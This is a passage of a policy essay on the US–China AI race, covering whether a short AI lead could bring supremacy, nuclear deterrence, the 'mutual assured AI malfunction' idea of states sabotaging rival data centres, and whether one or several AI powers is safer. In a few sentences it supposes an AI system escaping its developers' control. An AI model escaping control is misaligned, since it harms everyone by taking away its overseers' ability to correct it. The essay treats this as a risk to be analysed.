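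The gap could last longer if China is not trying to close it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI development as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to make extraordinary efforts once it "wakes up to AGI". CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Such preparation would be pointless if a leader could reliably keep its secrets.

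### Factories, electricity and minerals

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, points out that a country with good drone software still needs minerals, components, factories, energy and trained engineers to build the drones, and a way to move them to the battlefield. He also asks what it means to lead in AI, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories and vehicles. An AI advantage matters in war only if it is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures and lasts long enough for the leading country to deploy it.

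These requirements may be hard for the United States to meet. The film-maker and political scientist Charles Ferguson expects AI to reorder the sources of military power, but he writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that much will depend on whether America and Europe can reverse the "severe decline" of their defence and industrial sectors. Aschenbrenner predicted that robot factories would let the leader produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But he noted that in ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and thought China might be able to build the largest computing clusters faster than the United States. If victory depends on who can build robot factories quickly, China's industrial strength could offset some of the American lead in models.

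Physical growth also takes time. Forethought estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of machines, buildings and other physical capital might double in about a year. If the American economy, about a quarter of the world's, doubled every year while every other economy stood still, its share of world output would be about 32 percent after six months and would reach half after about 19 months. A lead of a few months is therefore too short for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, unless its factories can multiply much faster than this.

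Forethought considers faster growth possible. It imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals match its AI. To own more than the $400 trillion of capital in the rest of the world by then, the company would have to double its capital every month. Forethought first thought this unlikely but later found it more plausible, assuming AI would go through a burst of self-improvement before the nine months began.

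A country's share of world output matters because growth depends on the size of a trading bloc as well as its technology. If the United States stopped trading while it had only a quarter of world output, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. Forethought suggests that a lead in AI could raise the American share to about 70 percent, as industrialisation raised Britain's share, but this is a guess based on a single precedent. America and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this coalition would be most likely to outgrow the rest of the world by extending its chip controls and keeping its most valuable technology from authoritarian countries.

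Such a coalition could leave China far behind without making America supreme, if its members could still refuse American orders. Members might also worry that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding promises might prevent this, but a country such as Japan would want to know which promises Washington could not break.

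### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that even a very large lead in AI would let one country dictate to all the others. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss how fear of retaliation has made it hard for states to impose their will on nuclear-armed rivals. This deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that keeps this capability can refuse the most extreme demands even if its AI is much worse.

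Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence could take away a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of drones the size of mice might slip into a country and sabotage its weapons, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He wrote that there would be "no contest" if one side had a lead of a couple of years.

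A more recent version of the argument relies on lower costs. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then build the systems it needed for a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A country with weaker AI might be unable to build countermeasures in time. This version is more credible than Aschenbrenner's because it does not depend on unknown physics, but the systems would take years to build, and satellites and spies would probably detect the work.

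The attack would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, two would survive, and the chance that at least one would survive is 87 percent. Even with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each warhead, the chance that at least one would survive is 18 percent. Few governments would risk losing a city on those odds, especially since they could never rehearse the real attack.

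This calculation assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently of the others. A cyberattack on the command system might disable all of them at once, which makes it potentially the most dangerous method. But the attacker would have to be confident that the enemy had no backup. A nuclear power can also protect itself with fairly simple measures, such as building more warheads, using decoys or keeping its launch systems off computer networks. China is already expanding its arsenal rapidly, according to CNAS. North Korea's arsenal is much smaller and would be easier to destroy, so a lead in AI might eliminate some countries' deterrents long before it threatened Russia's.

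A lead in AI could make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone supremacy. Government Executive (2018) reported on a study by RAND, an American research organisation, based on workshops with experts in nuclear security and AI. The study found that even a modest improvement in a rival's ability to track its missiles could make a state feel much less secure. North Korea, China and Russia all rely partly on mobile launchers, which are safe only while they are hard to find. A state that feared for its launchers might build more weapons or consider striking first. The country ahead in AI would then face a more frightened rival that could still retaliate.

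### Can a country afford supremacy?

In October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in *Foreign Affairs* that paying for the AI race may matter more than reaching AGI first. They think a great power can rarely have technological leadership, global strategic commitments and generous welfare at home all at once, though it can usually have two of them (Huxiu's Chinese translation, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文*, 2026).

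Their main cautionary example is Britain. In 1906, the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete. This erased an advantage Britain had built over a century and gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, while the government was also introducing old-age pensions. After two world wars, Britain had debt of about 249 percent of its annual output and sold imperial assets to pay for victory and a welfare state.

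The United States spent more on interest than on defence in 2024, about $881 billion compared with about $874 billion, according to *Foreign Affairs*. China also has debt problems.

The economist Andrew Watt objects that debt in a country's own currency is not "a crushing burden", because the government can always issue the money to pay it. He thinks financial debt should be considered separately from the choice between military and civilian uses of real resources. This weakens the comparison with Britain, which owed much of its post-war debt in dollars. But a country still cannot use the same engineers and electricity for data centres, weapons and hospitals.

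Private companies pay for most American AI development, so the government does not have to choose directly between funding frontier models and funding pensions. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. Public budgets become a tighter constraint when a country tries to turn its lead into military supremacy. Taxpayers would have to pay for billions of drones and a missile shield, which investors have less reason to fund than a model they can sell to businesses. Voters may also object to the race for other reasons. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian Mallaby describes American policymakers as trying to stay ahead of China, reassure an anxious public and keep innovation alive, goals he thinks partly conflict.

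### Making a lead irreversible

A country that gained overwhelming superiority would still have to keep it. Forethought accepts that if technology reached its limits, lagging countries would catch up. It suggests that the leader could stay ahead by claiming unowned resources, above all in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country took most of that energy while it was far ahead, its rivals might never recover, even with equally good technology. But this would require enormous industrial expansion in space, and other countries would have strong reasons to demand a share before the leader took it.

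On Earth, the leader would probably have to act against its rivals directly, for example by disabling their data centres, cutting off their supplies or forcing them to accept limits on their AI. It would have to do so in the months or years when it was far enough ahead, and against countries that might still have nuclear weapons. Its rivals could also try to sabotage its AI before the leader got that far ahead.

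Some strategists think Washington should prepare for this period without trying to win it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND study by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, however AGI develops. They want it to make its AI industry more resilient and to be able to counter rivals' new military capabilities. Following this advice would require strong AI, but not a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

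A lead of a few months is therefore unlikely to produce lasting supremacy by itself. It could produce a short period of great superiority if AI research accelerates sharply and copying cannot keep pace. To make that superiority permanent, the leader would also need enough factories, a way to neutralise nuclear weapons, and a government willing to use its advantage to stop others from catching up. The United States could keep the best models without trying to hold others back, and the other great powers could remain independent, but they would have to judge in advance whether it would try.

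## How might rivals react to an American bid for supremacy?

Rivals would have to judge American intentions before the United States gained a decisive lead, so they could rely only on what Washington says and builds, and they may judge its intentions too harshly.

In what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, one state does something for its own safety, such as adding warships. Another cannot be sure that the ships are for defence, so it adds some of its own, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both spend more and neither is safer, even if neither wanted a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when states cannot tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. At least the second condition applies to AI. A model that finds software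 flaws so that its owner can fix them can also find flaws in an enemy's systems, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are being used to design medicines or drones.

The rivalry over AI already follows this pattern. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. As Transformer recounts, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then described America as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Washington later restricted chip sales. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), points out that the Biden administration promised a "small yard" with a high fence but kept extending the controls, adding chipmaking machines, software and memory. China worked harder at replacing American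 technology. Anthropic now cites China's hacking, its military use of AI and its closeness to the frontier as reasons to tighten the controls again.

A declared goal of dominance makes the security dilemma harder to escape. Governments usually have to infer a rival's intentions from its weapons, but Trump put "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in writing. The dilemma exists only if both sides want nothing more than safety. If the United States wanted the power to coerce everyone else, its rivals would be right to fear it, and reassurance would be useless. The government's documents contain no such plan, but a cautious planner in Beijing would find little in them to rule one out.

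### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that such fears will lead states to sabotage one another's AI projects, or at least threaten to. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was head of Scale AI at the time.

A rival's superintelligence could ruin a state in two ways. If the rival kept control of it, it might quickly develop weapons that nobody could counter, and perhaps even negate nuclear deterrence. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, including the rival's allies. A promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would do little to ease these fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured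 by such a promise from the United States.

A frightened state would also have the means to act, and it could escalate in steps. It could start by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage it by using insiders or hackers to spoil a model's training. If this failed, it could openly attack the computers that run the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that such strikes might target energy infrastructure as well as the chips.

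Because rivals could disable any state's project to achieve AI supremacy, no state could count on succeeding, and a sensible one would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The analogy is loose, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it can do harm. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who disabled its project.

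"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes the AI superpowers as already being in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. It advises Washington against a secret crash programme to build superintelligence first. The Wire China reports that several commissions and think tanks had called for such a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project. If the paper is right, then as long as China and Russia could wreck American data centres, the United States could not achieve the kind of AI dominance that would let it coerce them, and the weaker powers' threat of sabotage would keep the world multipolar.

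### Can rivals see the project and reach it?

The standoff holds only if rivals can see a dangerous project, reach it, recognise when it has gone too far, and stop it without starting a wider war. Critics have disputed whether rivals can do each of these things.

The largest data centres are easy to find because they are enormous and give off a lot of heat, but it is much harder to know what is happening inside them. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably, and that a sudden advance could surprise them. For instance, a better training method might double what a model can do without changing the building's appearance or electricity use. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts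 their proposals, and that inspections would help. This is a good argument for inspections, but their reply also implies that deterrence is unreliable without them.

Reaching the target looks easier. Hendrycks and Khoja say that data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Some targets will also be outside America. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

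But destroying a building may not end a project. The developer could keep copies of the model elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to train another. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* that the scheme assumes a stage at which outsiders can both detect progress and stop it for good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that sabotage would slow AI down without permanently halting it. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, since they hope only to gain some years for states to agree on a system of verification.

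Better security could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* observes that if projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience, which is nearly the opposite. Resilience makes sense for a country worried about criminals and spies, but it also gives Beijing more reason to fear a data centre that it cannot quietly disable.

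### Where is the red line?

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious threshold, the use of a nuclear weapon. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has no red line as clear. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

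The comparison with cyberattacks is useful but imperfect. A government knows when its power grid has failed, but AI research has become automated gradually, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when it no longer needed humans. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections would let states choose an earlier red line with more margin.

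### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise what may be the most damaging objection to deterrence by threat of sabotage. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or is sabotaged. Suppose Washington thought that sabotage had an 80 percent chance of stopping an American project. Carrying on would still leave a one-in-five chance of supremacy, which giving up would eliminate. The threat would deter Washington only if the wasted money and the risk of war outweighed that chance.

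Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose slower and less alarming methods. By refusing to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they show only that the threat would slow a determined rival, not that it would deter every state from trying.

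Rehman and colleagues also fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Their answer depends on the rival knowing that a project is a bid for dominance. That is hard to tell from outside, because American data centres used for such a bid would also serve millions of ordinary customers, and a company that says it is building a better commercial model may be telling the truth.

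Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced with RAND, addresses a related dispute over whether the greater danger comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the right description, the ambiguous period is especially dangerous, because a state that waits for certainty about a rival's progress may act too late to stop it.

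There is little evidence that the threat restrains anyone yet. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the contest between the two superpowers as barely controlled, limited only by financial and physical constraints. American companies openly plan to automate their own research, which MAIM is supposed to deter.

### An American proposal to attack first

In August 2026, a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, who served as a national security official under President Barack Obama, advised Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes considered how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader through infiltration or cyberattack, and suggested that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.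 Stokes also noted that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions".

The United States has the stronger AI industry, but an American security analyst wants it to prepare for being second. This advice answers critics who doubted that governments would think far enough ahead to consider sabotage, though a think tank's advice is not government policy. Americans worry about the reverse case, in which a rival that is behind sabotages the United States.

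Chinese media picked up Stokes's report within days. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), from a Shanghai news outlet, reported that Stokes wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need to strike Chinese data centres. It said the report exposed America's "black hand", and its headline cited an AI expert who attributed the talk of attacks to growing American anxiety. Stokes was writing about a contingency and also recommended diplomatic channels with China, but a suspicious reader in Shanghai would see the report as evidence of what Americans were planning.

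### When would sabotage be worth the risk?

A rival might sabotage an American AI project if it expected to lose more by doing nothing. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance that the project will leave it permanently subordinate, which it counts as a loss of 100. It counts the total harm it would suffer from attempting sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, as a loss of 20. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the rival would choose sabotage if it were sure to work.

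Now suppose the United States promises to share the benefits of its AI, and the rival believes the promise. The rival would then lose 50 instead of 100 if the United States won the race. Its expected loss falls to 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is less than the loss it would incur from sabotage, so it holds back.

| Situation | Chance of subordination | Size of the loss | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
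| **No promise** | 30% | 100 | 30 | Sabotage, at 20 |
| **Promise fully believed** | 30% | 50 | 15 | Hold back |
| **Even odds that America keeps its promise** | 30% | 75 | 22.5 | Sabotage, at 20 |
| **Promise fully believed, but fear grows** | 50% | 50 | 25 | Sabotage, at 20 |

In this example, an American promise changes the rival's decision only if the rival thinks it at least two-thirds likely that the United States will keep its word. As the last row shows, if talk of unchallenged dominance raised the rival's fear from 30 to 50 percent, even a trusted promise would no longer be enough.

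The numbers are invented, and real governments would disagree about all of them. A ruling party that expected to lose power might consider subordination so bad that no offer of medicines or economic growth would make up for it. Sabotage might also fail. With no promise on offer, the rival in the example would attack only if it thought sabotage had more than a two-thirds chance of working. The United States could therefore also protect itself by making sabotage harder or its consequences worse for the rival, but if this looked like preparation for a bid for supremacy, it would make the rival more afraid.

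### What would make a promise believable?

The main obstacle to reassuring China is that the United States would have to keep its promise after it no longer needed to. It would have good reason to offer reassurance before it had a decisive lead, but afterwards it could withdraw everything it had promised with few consequences, and Chinese leaders know this. Even a president who meant to keep the promise could not bind the next one to it.

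One remedy is to deliver the benefits early. A doubtful rival would value access to chips, medicines or models now more than a pledge to provide them after the race. But anything valuable enough to reassure China might also help it catch up, so Washington would have to accept a smaller lead in return for a lower risk of sabotage.

Inspections could also help, by letting each side check that the other was not secretly attempting a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and methods of confirming where chips are. The details of the nuclear precedent are discouraging, however. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that by early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests came down to how many on-site inspections each side would allow every year. The two sides never agreed on a number, and settled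 that summer for a treaty that left underground testing legal.

The most convincing assurance would be to leave the rival able to defend itself. If China kept a secure nuclear deterrent and capable AI of its own, it could punish a broken promise instead of relying on American goodwill. Hendrycks and colleagues end with a related idea, that states later develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits. This would suit a multipolar world well, but the United States would have to give up hope of unchallenged dominance. Amodei's coalition offers less reassurance, because China would have to stop competing, which is close to the outcome it would be trying to avoid.

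### Catching up, stealing and building blocs

China has less drastic options than attacking data centres, and it is already pursuing some of them. The most obvious is to develop its own AI faster. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Two to three months is at the low end of published estimates. The timing also does not prove that the controls helped China, since Chinese developers were distilling American models and renting American chips during the same period.

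In Guancha.cn, Cai expects American pressure to bring higher costs in the short term, more effort to replace American products in the medium term, and perhaps a different technological ecosystem in the long term. Cai also thinks the pressure could entrench the gap if Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work or make inferior substitutes, which is a more careful view than the common claim that pressure only makes China stronger.

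Rivals might prefer theft to sabotage, because theft reduces the leader's advantage and also gives the thief something useful. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. If a start-up could do this, a government's hackers probably could too. If China expected to steal whatever it needed, it would have less reason to resort to bombing.

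Beijing is also gathering partners, though not into a military alliance. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the organisers announced the establishment of a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. These measures could win China customers for its models and influence over AI rules, but they would do little to protect it from an American superintelligence.

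Russia has fewer choices because its AI industry is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is speculative, but the power furthest behind in AI could be the most dangerous to frighten, especially if, like Russia, it has thousands of nuclear weapons.

### Pressure over Taiwan

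The race for AI could most easily become entangled with an older dispute over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island, and American AI depends on chips made there. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this dependence as a serious weakness. A blockade could cut off most of America's new AI chips without an attack on American soil.

A blockade would be a slow way to stop a particular AI project, though. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, so a laboratory a few months from a breakthrough might still reach it. Over several years, a blockade would do far more damage, because America would lose most of the rapid growth in computing power on which its lead depends.

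American export controls have also weakened one of Beijing's reasons for restraint toward Taiwan, since Chinese companies that already can't buy the island's best chips would lose less if production there stopped. An invasion would still risk war with the United States, and Chinese manufacturers need many ordinary Taiwanese chips. AI alone therefore seems an unlikely reason to invade. It is more likely to affect when Beijing acts, or how both sides interpret a crisis. If American forces moved closer to Taiwan to protect the supply of chips, Beijing could easily see this as support for the island's independence.

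China could also put pressure on American AI without acting against Taiwan. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres use key components made in China, that an adversary could compromise many of these components, and that the supply chain is highly vulnerable to deliberate attempts to cut it off.

### Could a rival simply accept an American lead?

In the calculation above, a rival that put the chance of subordination below 20 percent would do nothing, even without a promise. Such a low estimate might be reasonable. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute argues that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones could probably follow closely. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, America might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb when the Soviet Union tested one four years after the first American test.

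A country that doubts the American bid will succeed has even less reason to panic. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst and considers the Chinese industry more resilient. If Di is right, a rival's best response is to let the United States keep spending money on its bid for supremacy.

### What do Chinese strategists think America wants?

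Chinese writers describe American aims in terms that many Americans would accept. Cai tells Guancha.cn that the first Trump administration tried to keep technology from particular Chinese companies, the Biden administration tried to control everything needed to build frontier AI, and the second Trump administration also wants the world to adopt American chips, models and standards. All three regarded China as the main competitor. Cai says Americans argue about how to compete and how much to sacrifice, but not about whether to compete. So an offer of restraint from one administration would not persuade Cai that the underlying aim had changed.

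In CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance draws a sharper moral contrast between a vision of AI as a strategic asset, guarded by export controls and alliances, and one of AI as a global public good. Xiao associates China with the second. The essay first appeared in a section of *China Daily*, a state newspaper, so it is partly an advertisement for Chinese policy. It also quotes President Xi Jinping, who told the Shanghai conference that China wanted AI to be "safe, secure and controllable".

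Xiao calls China and the United States "the world's two leading AI powers" and says they share a responsibility to cooperate on AI risks. This is more bipolar than China's usual language about a multipolar world. It also assumes the United States will have to deal with China as an equal, which the American goal of dominance does not.

Cai and Xiao write mostly about chips, markets and rules. They give much less attention to the fear, central to MAIM, that an American superintelligence will permanently subordinate China, perhaps because Chinese strategists think this unlikely. But what scholars write for the public is weak evidence of what military planners say in private, and a government preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres would not disclose its plans.

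### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

Most outside analysts think Beijing has priorities other than winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a two-way race powerful but misleading, because Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that the Communist Party sees AI as one tool among many for governing the country. China also has a practical reason to compete in other areas. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and the race to AGI.

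CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI, finds some truth in each, and calls the result "messy and still-developing". A state that wants only useful applications could quickly change its mind if American AI began to improve itself.

China's present conduct looks more like an effort to avoid depending on the United States than an attempt to reach superintelligence first. This makes an early attack on American data centres less likely, because a government that does not expect superintelligence soon has little reason to take such a risk. The risk of an attack could grow if Beijing came to believe that an American breakthrough was close. If China had not been racing, it could not quickly match the breakthrough and might see sabotage as its only defence.

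## Is one leading AI power safer than several?

Even if no rival tried to sabotage American AI, the world might be less safe with one leading AI power than with several. Scholars of international relations have argued since at least the 1960s about how many great powers are best for peace. People debating AI often make the same points without mentioning that dispute.

### One great power, two, or more

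Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) disputed the common view that American predominance would be short and violent. Great powers have often fought over which of them should lead, but he thought the United States was too far ahead for any other state to challenge it. He added, in a passage quoted in Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, that the United States could calm conflicts between other states, and that those states would find it easier to side with America than to arm against it. He worried most that Washington would lose interest in the rest of the world.

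By that reasoning, the Trump administration gives up part of what made American power peaceful when it rejects the global burdens that earlier administrations took on. The United States might still deter challengers, but it would do less to stop smaller states from fighting one another.

Monteiro doubts that a world with one great power is peaceful. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. Those 22 years accounted for less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. A sole great power has no equal to fight, but it often fights weaker states, which have no other great power to protect them if they defy it.

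Kenneth Waltz preferred a world with two great powers to one with several. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, an essay from the Cold War, he argued that each of two rivals always knows who its main enemy is and has to respond to what that enemy does. When there are several powers, each can hope that another will deal with a threat. Powers of similar strength also need their allies, so a reckless ally can drag them into war. In 1914 Germany had to back Austria-Hungary, because the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 the United States could oppose Britain and France over their attack on Suez, because its own security did not depend on theirs.

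Waltz conceded that two rivals tend to overreact to each other. He thought miscalculation was worse, because overreaction led at most to unnecessary spending on arms and some limited wars. Overreaction may do more harm with AI. If Washington responded to a Chinese advance by rushing out a system it could not control, it would lose much more than money. Waltz also thought it helped that the two superpowers hardly traded and could leave each other alone, which America and China cannot easily do.

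In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz called unipolarity the least durable arrangement of power. He argued that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even if they behave well, other states worry about how they will behave later, and so arm themselves or form alliances. He listed the European Union, China and Japan among the likely new great powers. Only China has come close since. Wohlforth expected any state to need many decades to match America in even one of the basic elements of power, but China already leads in electricity and critical minerals. Waltz seems to have been right about the direction of change, but his theory could not predict how fast it would come.

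Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards many. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* explains their two reasons. With several powers, an opponent on one issue is often a partner on another, so hostility is less likely to harden. Each power must also divide its attention. In a system of five, it can give each of the others only a quarter of its attention on average, compared with all of it in a system of two equal powers, so arms races are less likely to escalate.

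The point about attention applies poorly to AI. A country builds warships with particular enemies in mind, but AI good enough to overpower one rival would probably help against all of them. A state with four competitors would therefore have no reason to develop AI more slowly than a state with one. It might even hurry more, because any of the four could develop such AI first.

Wayman used wars between 1815 and 1965 to test both sides of the debate, and separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. In the twentieth century, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, but war was more likely when most states belonged to two hostile blocs. Only the finding about power also held in the nineteenth century. If the twentieth-century pattern applies to AI, the safest arrangement would be two strong powers and many other countries that deal with both. Amodei's coalition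 would deny chips to outsiders, which might divide the world into blocs until most countries had joined.

This history is weak evidence, though. The Stimson Center calls the evidence for the dangers of multipolarity "mostly circumstantial". By its account, the world has not been multipolar since the invention of nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell whether the superpowers avoided war because there were only two of them or because each could destroy the other.

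The years since 1991 are an even poorer guide to coercive AI dominance, because Russia and China could still deter America when it was the sole great power. Monteiro limits his theory to this situation and says it would no longer apply if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad.

### Why one leader might be safer

The safety argument for a single leader begins with the time that a large lead leaves for testing. Suppose a laboratory needs two months to test a new model properly. If its nearest rival is one month behind, the laboratory will lose first place by testing, and perhaps customers and investors. If the rival is a year behind, testing uses only a sixth of the lead. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute. Karpf agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but attacks Amodei's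 proposals in the rest of the article.

This describes the leader better than the follower. A laboratory a year behind is unlikely to catch up by being careful, so it may cut more corners than it would in a close race.

Fewer developers would also be easier to oversee. Amodei wants American law to require outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Such a law would bind only companies that American courts can reach, but it could cover every frontier laboratory if all of them were American.

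More developers also mean more chances of a disaster. If each of five developers had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23 percent. But developers use similar methods and may share blind spots, so each extra developer would probably add less danger than in this example.

Amodei's other argument for a democratic lead is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. An army of autonomous drones might carry out unlawful orders that soldiers might refuse. AI could also infer the most private details of everyone's lives from their data, which would help the police find opponents before they organised.

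That is a good reason to stop a dictatorship from dominating the world. It is a weaker reason to seek a lead of a year or two, because a government can watch its own citizens with AI that is well behind the frontier. An American lead might prevent Beijing from imposing its system on other countries, but it would not stop surveillance within China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted America to win first and make the world safe afterwards. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), his plan was for Washington to negotiate from its position of strength and then oversee an international safety regime for superintelligence. He assumed the United States would regard such a regime as an important goal. That assumption is hard to rely on when the president has called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a hoax.

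### Why several might be safer

If a single country led in AI and misused its power, nobody could stop it. Waltz recalled that America's founders distrusted power without checks and balances, and asked whether unbalanced power is any less dangerous between countries than within one. Amodei accepts the need for checks within a country. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state. But he wants a coalition of democracies to predominate internationally, where no court or legislature could overrule them. Members of the coalition might restrain one another, but only if America's allies were strong enough to resist Washington.

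Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

Several powers also need not all make the same mistakes. If one country handed its courts or its economy to a flawed AI, it would mainly harm itself, and others could learn from what went wrong. A sole leader might impose the same error on everyone. But having several powers doesn't help against an engineered virus or an AI that escapes control, because one careless developer could harm the whole world. Several powers are therefore safer if the main danger is misuse of AI or bad government with it, and one is safer if the main danger is an accident that nobody can contain. Even the essay *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about concentrated power, acknowledges that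 high safety standards may be harder to coordinate when development is spread out.

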